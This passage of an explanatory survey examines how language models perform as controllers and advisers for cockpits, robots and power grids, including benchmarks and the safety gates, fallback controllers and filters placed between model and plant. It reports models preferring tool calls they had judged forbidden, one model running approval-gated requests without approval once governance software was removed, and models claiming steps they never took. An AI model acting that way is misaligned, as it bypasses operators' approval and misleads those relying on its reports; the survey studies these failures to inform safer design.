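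Sobotka and colleagues then altered the models' activations to change their beliefs about the opponent. This moved the choice of action in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the beliefs into the prompt changed the actions much more but did not consistently raise the payoff, so a model can respond strongly to a correct statement and still choose the wrong action.

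Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found a similar separation in September, in a setting closer to a control room. Three open-weight models worked in a simulated office where some tool calls were possible but against the rules. A model could correctly answer "BLOCK" when asked whether to allow or block such a call, yet give the same call the highest probability when asked what to do next. This happened in 16 of 60 cases for Qwen3-32B, 35 for Mistral Small and all 60 for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers scored the probabilities of prepared actions rather than letting the models act freely, so the results show preferences, not completed violations.

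Probe results suggest that the models still have the relevant information when they choose an action, which counts against information loss as an explanation for their wrong actions. A probe trained while the models were judging a call could still tell permitted from forbidden calls while they were choosing one, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. But this information had little influence on the action. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards "BLOCK", the judgement changed readily, but the effect on the action was only 1% to 4% of the effect of pushing on the action directly. A written "BLOCK" in the prompt, however, changed the models' preferences strongly.

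The third study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. The study estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action under its own apparent beliefs. The loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, although the probes identified its position less accurately after reasoning. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

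That drop in the loss is only rough evidence. Okcu and colleagues had to infer what the model valued from its choices, and their formula predicted 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% after. Random guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. They also fitted the formula separately for each condition, so the two losses may not be on quite the same scale.

A simpler measurement is more convincing. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a direction, and found that its choice typically settled about halfway through. When the text announced a decision, it usually did so hundreds of tokens later. An operator who reads the second half of such an explanation may be reading about a choice the model has already made.

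Text had far more influence on the models' actions than the internal signals did. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the action followed the transplanted text, while editing the activations had little effect. This is a reason to have a model write out its diagnosis before it acts, so that the text can influence the action. Having other software read a "BLOCK" and refuse the command is safer still, because the outcome then doesn't depend on how the model responds to its own words. All these results come from open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, and the link between judgement and action may be stronger in the largest models.

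### How far reasoning narrows the gap

Tests of tool use give a broader view of what reasoning does, because they need no access to a model's internals. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks and ran each task twice. The model first had only to list the tools the task required, and in the other run it carried out the task and chose its tools freely. The researchers then took the share of tasks in which a model listed the right tools but used the wrong ones, and subtracted the share in which it listed the wrong tools but used the right ones.

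For tasks that required tools, this gap was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the version trained to reason first. Switching on reasoning reduced the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.0 to 3.9 points. The ordinary Qwen model usually identified that it needed a tool but often failed to call it, much as one smart-home agent detected that the car charger was off but did not turn it on. The reasoning version of Qwen largely avoided this failure. However, reasoning does not guarantee a small gap, since DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, had a gap of 44.5 points.

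Mixed tasks, in which some steps needed a tool and others did not, were much harder. GPT-5.5 listed the right tools and then used the wrong ones in 57% of them. GPT-4o had a gap of zero, but only because it got both the list and the action wrong in 89% of cases. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model uses the tools it correctly lists, or that it rarely lists the right ones. GPT-5.5 mostly listed the right tools, and its errors came when it acted.

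When a task needed no tools, reasoning seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse. The share of tasks in which it correctly listed no tools and then called one anyway rose from 23% to 42%. Li and colleagues count such calls as errors because they waste time and money. In a control loop, many of them would be good practice. A controller that rereads a sensor, or has a program subtract 40 from 54, takes a moment to avoid being wrong about the state of the plant. An unnecessary call that changes the plant could do harm, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of call.

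### Contradictory instructions

Sometimes the correct action is to say that the instructions can't all be followed. Operators may be under a standing order to keep a line below a certain load and then receive a request that would push it above that limit. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested similar conflicts in ordinary writing tasks, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

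When asked directly whether an instruction contradicted itself, most proprietary models did well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged an F1 score of 87.3%. When simply given the task, it mentioned the problem in only 45% of cases with one or two contradictions. In 36% it asked which requirement to follow, and in 9% it explained how it had resolved the conflict itself. GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5% of cases.

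This is weaker evidence of a knowing-doing gap than it first appears, because a question about contradictions prompts the model to look for them, while a model given only the task may never look. The distinction doesn't help an operator, who receives a finished answer without a warning whether the model noticed a contradiction and failed to act on it or never looked for one.

When two requirements conflicted, the models were also more likely to follow the one that came later in the text. This would be dangerous in a control room, because a safety limit usually comes first, in the permanent instructions, and the request that violates it comes afterwards. The tests put both requirements in a single user message, so models might follow a limit more reliably if it were in separate system instructions.

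He and colleagues got the models to point out contradictions by telling them to check for them and ask before proceeding. When an instruction contained one contradiction, the share of GPT-4o's answers that didn't mention it fell from 97% to 4%. But GPT-4o then also asked for clarification on 40% of instructions that contained no contradiction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did best on these, still asked on 22%. Newer models may strike a better balance, but every conflict detector has to trade missed contradictions against false alarms. An operator who has to answer a needless question about every third or fourth instruction will soon stop reading the questions carefully.

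A separate program could check numerical limits without asking the operator so often. It would compare the requested load with the line's limit and ask only when the load exceeds the limit. Contradictions in ordinary language are harder to check this way, and the language model's question may be the only warning an operator gets about them.

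## Completing a whole procedure, every time and in time

An emergency procedure can easily contain twenty actions, and the operator has to carry out all of them. If a model gets each action right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it gets all twenty right is

0.99<sup>20</sup> = 0.82

so it fails in nearly one emergency in five. To complete 99% of such procedures, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 actions.

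Real errors are rarely independent. With the same 99% average per step, the share of perfect runs could be as low as 80%, if no run contains more than one error, or as high as 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few runs. One wrong step often leads to another, as in the series of "Roger" replies on the San Francisco flight, and this clustering raises the share of perfect runs. An average score per step therefore can't show how often a model finishes a procedure, and measuring that requires running the whole procedure several times.

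### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. They cover 12 kinds of emergency, such as an electrical fire or engine failure after take-off, in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft while the language model reads the instruments and works the switches through tool calls.

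The model can start an engine or extinguish a fire only by setting the right controls to the right positions, in some cases in the right order. The goals and 259 safety constraints come from the manufacturer's handbook for each aircraft. For example, the model must not shut down the engine that still works, or open the cabin vents before an electrical fire is out. The simulator carries out dangerous commands without flagging them, and a violation still counts if the model later puts the switch back. A run succeeds only if it reaches every goal and never breaks a constraint.

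Twelve models attempted every task three times, which makes 2,628 runs. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks completed in all three runs | Same, if all tasks were equally hard | Runs that broke no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 38% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 21% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 20% | 90.4% |
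| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 15% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 10% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 79.9% |

### The same task, three times

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and completed 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%) in all three attempts. If every run had an independent 72.6% chance of success, whatever the task, it would have done so on only 0.726<sup>3</sup>, or 38%, of the tasks, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. On the other 34 tasks, it failed in 60 of 102 runs. It put out the Cessna's engine fire in all six attempts but handled the Piper's engine fire correctly in only one of twelve.

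When failures cluster in certain tasks, a developer can look for those tasks and leave them to a person. But three successes in a row don't prove that a model is reliable at a task, because a model with an 80% chance of success would get three in a row about half the time.

The published totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in at least 21 of the other 34 tasks. Across all twelve models, 31% of model-task combinations had mixed results, even though the aircraft, the fault and the instructions were identical each time. An operator can therefore infer little from one successful demonstration about whether the next attempt will succeed.

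### Unfinished procedures

Of the 2,628 runs, 1,604 failed. Only 296 of the failed runs broke a safety constraint, and the other 1,308 (82% of failures) were incomplete. In most of the failed runs (1,068), the model reached every goal that Yuan and colleagues had marked as critical but missed at least one other goal, even though the prompt included a warning that normal readings don't mean a procedure is complete.

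A run that broke no constraint was not necessarily safe. Of the 516 runs that missed a critical goal, at most 276 can also have broken a constraint. At least 240 runs broke no constraint but still failed to achieve the essential purpose of the procedure, such as restarting an engine or putting out a fire. Software that blocks forbidden commands would have had nothing to block in these runs, because the danger came from commands the model never gave.

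### Six kinds of failure

To find out why runs failed, the researchers read all 557 failed runs by four models that show their reasoning: Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not among the four. The researchers found six kinds of failure, and a single run could contain several.

Inconsistency was the most common problem, affecting 54.4% of the failed runs. Without giving a reason, the model skipped a step that it carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, or set a control correctly and later changed it to a wrong value. In 39.1% of these runs, the model did give a reason for departing from the handbook. For example, when the Piper's engine was on fire, DeepSeek-V4-Pro closed the cowl flap, a panel that lets cooling air out of the engine compartment, "to starve fire of oxygen". The idea is plausible, but the handbook requires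 the flap to be open.

A model left some steps out of every run of an emergency and never mentioned them in its reasoning, so it probably didn't know them. In other runs, it listed a step and then skipped it, or reported at the end that it had done something it hadn't.

In the other two kinds of failure, the model read the instruments but either acted against a reading or misinterpreted it. Qwen3.7-Max acted against a reading when it saw the warning ELECTRICAL FIRE at turn 19 and ended the task at turn 20. It also misinterpreted an active fire warning as "likely a latched warning from the event", meaning a signal that stays on after its cause has gone.

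One run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how these failures combine. The model decided that the standby battery "should probably stay in ARM" and left it connected. It then correctly cut the main power, closed the vents and discharged the extinguisher, but in the simulator the fire can't go out until the battery is off. Five checks in a row returned ELECTRICAL FIRE. The model supposed that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things", though nothing in the cockpit supported this. It opened the vents, switched the power back on and finished with the warning still showing.

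Stronger models seem to forget less but don't seem much less prone to wrong beliefs. Yuan and colleagues sorted missed goals and broken constraints by whether the model had given a reason. Failures where the model gave no reason fell from 526 for Qwen3.5-122B, the weakest of the four models, to 114 for Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Failures where it gave a reason stayed between 117 and 164 for all four.

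Models from different companies also made some of the same errors. All four opened the vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was on, and three closed the cowl flap on the burning engine. Such shared errors occurred in four of the twelve kinds of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the 20 tasks involving those four kinds, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models. A second model asked to review a plan might therefore well approve the same mistake.

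### Working without a checklist

The models had to recall every procedure. They could look up weather, regulations and performance data, but had no emergency checklist. This is a harder test than pilots normally face, since under the Cessna handbook, pilots are expected to memorise only the immediate actions, which are printed in bold. The 72.6% therefore combines recall with execution, and doesn't measure how reliable a model would be with the checklist.

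A checklist would probably prevent many of the failures, because the models often omitted steps that they had carried out in another run of the same task. This was true of more than half of the omitted steps for ten of the twelve models. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted few steps, and it had carried out 88% of them in another run. The checklist would also settle the question of the cowl flap.

It might help less when a model explains a warning away. The handbook already requires certainty that the fire is out before the vents are opened, and a model that takes the warning for a leftover signal may conclude that this condition is met. Knowledge of the handbook also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Qwen3.5-397B was about as accurate as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation, but it completed 18.7% of its cockpit runs, compared with 46.1% for DeepSeek.

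The evaluation included no Claude models and none of the models OpenAI and Google released this autumn, so the best success rate is probably higher now.

### How much delay a loop can bear

The simulated cockpit changes only when the model acts, so a fire doesn't spread while the model generates a reply. Some tasks reward urgency by requiring the best gliding speed to be one of the model's first few settings, but the published results count replies rather than seconds.

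GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 13.4 replies per run, and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 34.7. At eight seconds a reply, the time Bai and colleagues allowed for leading models operating robot arms, a run would take roughly 1.8 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.6 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A Cessna 172 without power sinks roughly 750 feet a minute, so it would lose about 1,300 feet in the shorter run and 3,500 feet in the longer one. After an engine failure at 1,000 feet, the plane would reach the ground before either model completed the procedure.

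When a controller has to make corrections continuously, delay can cause harm even if each correction is right for the reading that prompted it. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, a bather who feels cold water turns up the heat, feels no change and turns it up again. The combined effect of both turns then makes the water too hot, and the bather turns the heat down too far.

Suppose the error in some quantity swings back and forth, and the controller pushes against it. If a delay makes each push arrive half a cycle late, the push acts in the same direction as the error and makes the swings larger.

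Whether the swing then grows depends on how strong the push is. Most plants respond weakly to fast changes, so there is a frequency at which one trip round the loop returns a swing at exactly its original size. Engineers call this the crossover frequency. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop can bear at that frequency before its corrections start to feed the swing. A delay of *d* seconds adds a lag of *d* times the frequency, so

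longest tolerable delay = phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency (in radians per second)

A phase margin of 45 degrees, a common design choice, is an eighth of a cycle. With a crossover at 1 radian per second, a cycle lasts 6.3 seconds, so the loop can tolerate a delay of about 0.8 seconds. With a crossover at 10 radians per second, the limit is 0.08 seconds. A loop at its limit oscillates indefinitely, so a safe design has to keep the delay well below that limit.

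A language model that issues one command per reply adds more delay than its reply time. If a reply takes eight seconds, the sensor reading it is based on is eight seconds old when the command goes out and sixteen seconds old when the next command replaces it, for an average of twelve seconds. With a 45-degree phase margin, the loop's cycle must last at least eight times that average, or 96 seconds.

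| Time per reply | Average age of the reading in use | Shortest cycle at crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds (50 commands a second) | 0.03 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| 0.2 seconds (small model steering one drone) | 0.3 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 8 seconds (leading models operating robot arms) | 12 seconds | 96 seconds |

### Which roles the delay leaves open

A language model that takes eight seconds to reply can't directly control anything that needs correcting within seconds, such as an aircraft's attitude, a robot's balance or the frequency of a grid that has just lost a generator. A designer can slow some loops down to suit the model by making the corrections gentler, but disturbances then last longer. This doesn't work for a standing robot, which falls over unless it is corrected quickly.

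Slow responses don't affect planning, because plans aren't needed within seconds. A language model can also still supervise a process whose targets change over minutes or hours. In Alhazmi's tests on a simulated chemical plant, the scheduled checks were two hours apart.

Whether a model can advise a controller in time depends on the emergency. Aircraft A and B have 4.4 minutes before they lose separation, which is enough for a model to call a detector, compare a few manoeuvres and leave the controller time to decide. A runway conflict with eight seconds left doesn't allow time for even one reply.

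The calculation has to use the slowest possible reply, which may take much longer than the average one. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting language models to robots, attributes the high latency between commands to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds, and both vary. An unusual situation is likely to need more reasoning than a routine one, so the longest wait may come in an emergency. Reasoning also helps models act on their own diagnoses, so cutting it to save time could bring back errors it had removed.

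### Language models driving robots

Direct control has gone furthest with robots. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes an attempt to have the model control a four-legged robot's walking by sending 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model could not respond fast enough. Robot arms were easier, since Astra only had to choose where the gripper should go and conventional software worked out the joint angles. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

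Anthropic also found in tests of earlier models that success depended on how the model was connected to the robot. Models that had to control the joints directly mostly failed, while models supervising a controller already trained to move the robot completed real tasks.

Using ready-made movement routines doesn't always help, though. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of running a two-armed robot with GPT-6 Astra. Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests when it steered from camera images, after adjustments for latency. It succeeded in only 25% of trials on the easier test when it chose from a menu of predefined movements by their text descriptions.

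The broadest recent test of general-purpose models is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. After five practice episodes per task, it could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

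Astra's failures cluster by task, much like those in the cockpit. It succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of the 70 episodes on the other seven tasks. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry was in the washing machine at the end. Partial credit raises Astra's score to 71.0, but that score is less relevant if an unfinished job is dangerous.

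Physical robots are harder to control, but progress is fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, which repeated 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, a task other models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from another real-robot benchmark. On the hardest tasks, the best language model fully succeeded one time in ten and took about 30 minutes per completed task. The 30 minutes evidently include failed attempts, because Playground expects the figure to drop to three minutes if the success rate reaches nine in ten.

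Much of the time goes into recovering from imprecise movements. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test from October in which a complete system averaged 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes per task. When the researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the system averaged 35.6 decisions and 58.3 minutes, and its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%.

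The highest success rate comes from a specialised model on a production line. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model of the same name, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, so one model again supervised while another acted.

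The 96% and Astra's 61% measure different things, because the factory robots repeated one job in a fixed setting, whereas Astra had ten different jobs in rooms it had never seen. 凤凰网科技 adds that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counted as one success. If a success was placing a single bracket correctly, the robots would fill a container of 20 correctly only 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or 44%, of the time. If a success was filling a whole container of 20 correctly, they must have placed about 99.8% of the brackets correctly.

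## Automatic checks between the model and the plant

The best language model in the cockpit test succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, which is far too few for a controller with direct authority over a power grid. Engineers can put conventional software between the model and the plant to stop some of the model's mistakes from reaching the equipment. This software has four main designs, and one system can combine several.

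| Design | Receives | Computes | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver delegation | The model's request to run a named program | The numbers, such as power flows and voltages | Invented results |
| Safety gate | A proposed command and the state estimate | The state that the command would lead to | Commands that would break a listed limit |
| Fallback controller | A proposed command and the state estimate | Whether a simple controller could still keep the plant safe afterwards | Commands that would put the plant beyond recovery |
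| Safety filter | A proposed command and the state estimate | The safe command closest to the proposed one | The unsafe part of a command |

### Solvers that do the arithmetic

Rojas and colleagues recommend solver delegation, in which the model chooses a program and its inputs, and the program does the calculation. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested six models this way on a standard network with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. All six succeeded every time they were asked for the cheapest workable generator settings.

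The result still depends on the input the model sends to the solver. Jin and colleagues also had each model identify the five lines whose loss would do the most harm. Five models listed the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported 165%. A solver returns the same result for the same input, so GPT-5 Mini must have sent a different input or misreported the result.

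A solver can also report success when its figures make no physical sense. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the solver found a solution in which customers used 4,242 MW but generators produced only 3,868 MW. The language model flagged the difference and advised the user to check the load figures.

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) let the model call only nine approved programs, which worked on a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The model could not write numbers in its answers, so it wrote a label for each result, such as F1, and other software filled in the value with its unit and time. The software also limited the number of steps and required an operator's approval before it ran certain programs.

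These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models. When the researchers removed the software, one of the same models ran, without approval, all 45 requests that required it, and only 39% of its answers contained numbers that the data fully supported.

With the rules in place, that model still failed about 6% of its tasks. Three times, the operator asked it to simulate the loss of two lines and it proposed simulating the loss of only one. The solver would have produced correct numbers for the wrong outage. None of the nine programs sends commands to the grid, so the perfect record shows that the software controlled the model's access to programs and numbers, but not that the model would operate a grid safely.

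Choosing the right program is a common weak point. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right one in 84% of 50 scenarios in *Grid-Mind*, a system for studying new connections to a power grid (Shamseldein, 2026).

Models do better when they have few choices and can test each one. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude models a simulated solar plant that failed all eight of its quality tests. The models could change only four control settings and could rerun the tests after each change, up to five times. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the plant in all ten of their runs, usually with a single change, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. A bad guess only used up a simulation, but on a live grid it could have tripped the plant.

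### A gate that simulates each command

Suppose two lines each carry 60 MW to a town, and each can safely carry 100 MW. A model proposes to switch one off for repairs. The command has the right format and names a real line, but it would push all 120 MW onto the other line, 20 MW over its safe limit.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a safety gate for power grid commands. The gate first checks that the command is one of four permitted types: changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting off part of the load, or doing nothing. It also checks that the equipment named in the command exists and that any number is within range.

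The gate then applies the command to a copy of the current state and calculates the flow on every line, using a standard approximation in which flow is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between the line's ends. If the network would stay connected and every line flow, generator output and load reduction would stay within its limit, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it sends nothing to the grid, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

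Rafy proves that no released command can break the listed limits, assuming that every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the simulation exactly predicts the limited quantities. This follows because the gate releases a command only if the predicted state is within limits, and the last assumption ensures that the real state will match the prediction.

Rafy tested the gate on a 14-bus network, using a random command generator instead of a language model. In 500 trials, the generator proposed 421 unsafe commands. A check of the format alone let all of them through, while the full gate let none through and usually took less than half a millisecond. But the gate's calculation was also used to decide which commands counted as unsafe, so, as Rafy acknowledges, this result shows only that the program follows its own rule.

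### A fallback controller

A plant can be within its limits now and still be certain to break them later. Suppose the voltage at some point on the grid must stay below 105% of its normal value. It is now at 103%, and a proposed command would raise it by 1.2 percentage points a second. A gate that checks the predicted voltage one second ahead would approve the command, because the voltage would then be 104.2%.

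Suppose also that the only backup is a simple controller that can reduce the rate of rise by 0.5 points per second every second. If it takes over at 104.2%, the voltage will climb by another

1.2² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1.44 points

before it stops rising, and will reach 105.6%. The backup would have had to take over before the command went out.

The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the module checks whether the simple controller could still take over afterwards and keep the plant safe. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.

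*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unverified program may rearrange a list but may not add, delete or change any item. A verified program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right, but the decision module only has to establish that the plant would remain recoverable.

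Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this to voltage in a microgrid, a small network that can run separately from the main grid. The complex controller was a neural network. The fallback was a droop controller, a common type that adjusts voltage in proportion to how far the power is from its target. To decide when to switch, they used a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. While the fallback controller is in charge, *h* also satisfies

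rate of change of *h* + σ(*h*) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. If *h* falls to zero, its rate of change can't be negative, so it can't fall any further. A plant that starts with a positive *h* therefore stays safe under the fallback. The module switches to the fallback when

predicted *h* after the next step − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

or when the plant is so close to the edge of its modelled range that the error bound may no longer hold.

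Damare and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the plant safe as long as it starts in a recoverable state and behaves as the equations describe. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a language model could replace the neural network. Finding *h* is the hard part. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019) calls the computation "not trivial" and starts by treating each inverter, the device that connects a solar panel or battery to the grid, as if it were isolated.

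### Replacing an unsafe command

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. One way to build it is to use the same inequality and choose the command *u* that minimises

(*u* − model's command)²

among all commands for which the rate of change of *h* plus σ(*h*) is at least zero. Suppose only one of the town's two lines is in service and a model tells a power station at the far end to send 130 MW through it. The filter would send 100 MW, the most the line can carry.

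A filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one may do the opposite of what the model commanded. Aircraft B, flying at 420 knots, can avoid aircraft A at any speed below about 290 knots or above about 442. If the model commands B to slow to 380 knots, the closest safe speed is 442, so the filter makes B speed up instead. Unless the filter's designers have included the aircraft's own limits, it changes a command of 350 knots to 290, which is too slow for an airliner at cruising altitude.

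When the software changes a command, it also has to report the change to the model. Otherwise the log will contain a command that the plant never received, and the model will plan its next step from an incorrect plant state. For commands with no intermediate values, such as opening a switch, a filter usually has to refuse the command or choose a quite different action.

### Actions the model never proposes

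Most failures in the cockpit test were unfinished procedures, which a check that only blocks commands can't complete. *PowerAgentBench-SS*, a grid benchmark by Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), shows the same weakness. The model had to find the 20 worst of 1,035 pairs of lines or other connections that could fail together on a 39-bus network, but it could simulate only 80 pairs. Separate software then recomputed every case to score the model's report.

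On average, GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst cases. A simple program that tried the most heavily loaded pairs first found 52%, and choosing pairs at random found 8%. GPT-5.5 had simulated every pair it reported, so checking its evidence would not have revealed that its report omitted, on average, 14 of the 20 worst cases.

The models could also adjust generators to reduce the overloads, but none of the four tried. A scripted program that made such adjustments reduced the average severity of the 20 worst cases by about 8%. The task apparently allowed these adjustments but didn't require them, so the models may not have disobeyed an instruction. In a control room, though, a safety gate would have recorded a perfect run even though nobody had addressed the overloads.

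Blocking a command can leave a danger in place. When TwinGridShield rejects a bad remedy for an overloaded line, the line stays overloaded until somebody proposes a better one. A fallback controller can act instead, but only in ways its designers built in. For example, a droop controller can steady the voltage but can't restart a power station. A program that could supply every missing action would be a complete controller, leaving the language model little to do.

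For written procedures, a simpler but partial remedy is software that stores the list of required steps and keeps the procedure open until measurements confirm each one. This would catch a forgotten switch, but it wouldn't help in an emergency that has no written procedure.

### Errors in the gate's own model

Suppose the town now needs 90 MW and the gate's records give each line a rating of 100 MW, but the true rating is 80 MW. The gate will approve switching off one line, and the other will overload.

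To measure this effect, Rafy gave the gate wrong data and counted the share of unsafe commands it accepted.

| Size of error | True line ratings lower than recorded | Load measurements wrong in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

The load errors were random, up to the size shown, and could partly cancel out, whereas the rating errors all overstated the lines' capacity. These percentages don't predict what would happen on a real grid, because Rafy assigned the ratings so that the limits would often matter, and the random generator favoured severe violations.

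A safety margin would help. If the gate had allowed only 80% of each recorded rating, it would have rejected every command that got through because of the 20% rating error. It would also have rejected some safe commands when the ratings were correct. A margin on line ratings doesn't prevent violations of limits the gate doesn't calculate. TwinGridShield doesn't calculate voltage, so it could approve a command that keeps every line within its rating but lets the voltage fall too low.

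### When the gate and the model share a mistake

If the language model and the gate use the same wrong rating, the gate's approval adds little reassurance. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous command one time in 100, and a gate misses one dangerous command in ten. If their errors are independent, a dangerous command gets through one time in 1,000. Now suppose half of the model's dangerous commands result from wrong records that the gate also uses, and the gate misses all of those. The rate becomes

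0.5% + 0.5% × 0.1 = 0.55%

which is more than five times as high.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem in November on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The gate had to decide whether groups of installations could export more power without raising the voltage above 105% of normal. One simulation represented the true grid, and the gate used another built from the operator's records. Xia then put ordinary errors into the records.

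Xia also tested a gate with two extra checks. The gate first read the voltage from smart meters at the four points where the request should raise it most, and added the predicted rise to each reading. If a meter reads 104.1% and the predicted rise is 1.2 points, the gate rejects the request, even if its own estimate of the present voltage is lower. If all four points passed, the gate then carried out a quarter or half of the request and compared the actual rise with the prediction.

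| | Ordinary gate | With meters and trial step | With a 0.5% voltage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe requests approved** | | | |
| Solar installation recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% | 13% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Voltage regulator's setting misreported by one step | 14% | 1% | 0% |
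| **Safe requests rejected when records were correct** | 3% | 22% | 51% |

A phase is one of the three circuits in a three-phase supply, and impedance is a line's opposition to alternating current. The ordinary gate already tested statistically for measurements that don't fit the network model, and this test caught larger errors, such as a wrongly recorded switch.

The independent readings greatly reduced unsafe approvals. A simple margin did about as well against wrong phases and better against the other three errors, but it rejected more than twice as many safe requests. Both rejection rates would be much lower in ordinary operation, because Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit. Independent readings also made it much harder to mislead the gate by deliberately corrupting its data.

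Wrong phase labels were the hardest error to catch, partly because the meters weren't fully independent. The records that placed a solar installation on the wrong phase also assigned each meter to a phase. New measurements therefore help less if the gate needs an old record to interpret them.

Xia also gave Claude models access to the meters and had them handle requests. The models often compared the estimate with the meters without being told to. With wrong phase labels and no gate, a script that relied on the records caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe cases, while Haiku 5.5 caused them in four, Sonnet 5.5 in one and Opus 5.5 in none. Even when the records were right, the models released only 68% to 76% of the power that was safe to release.

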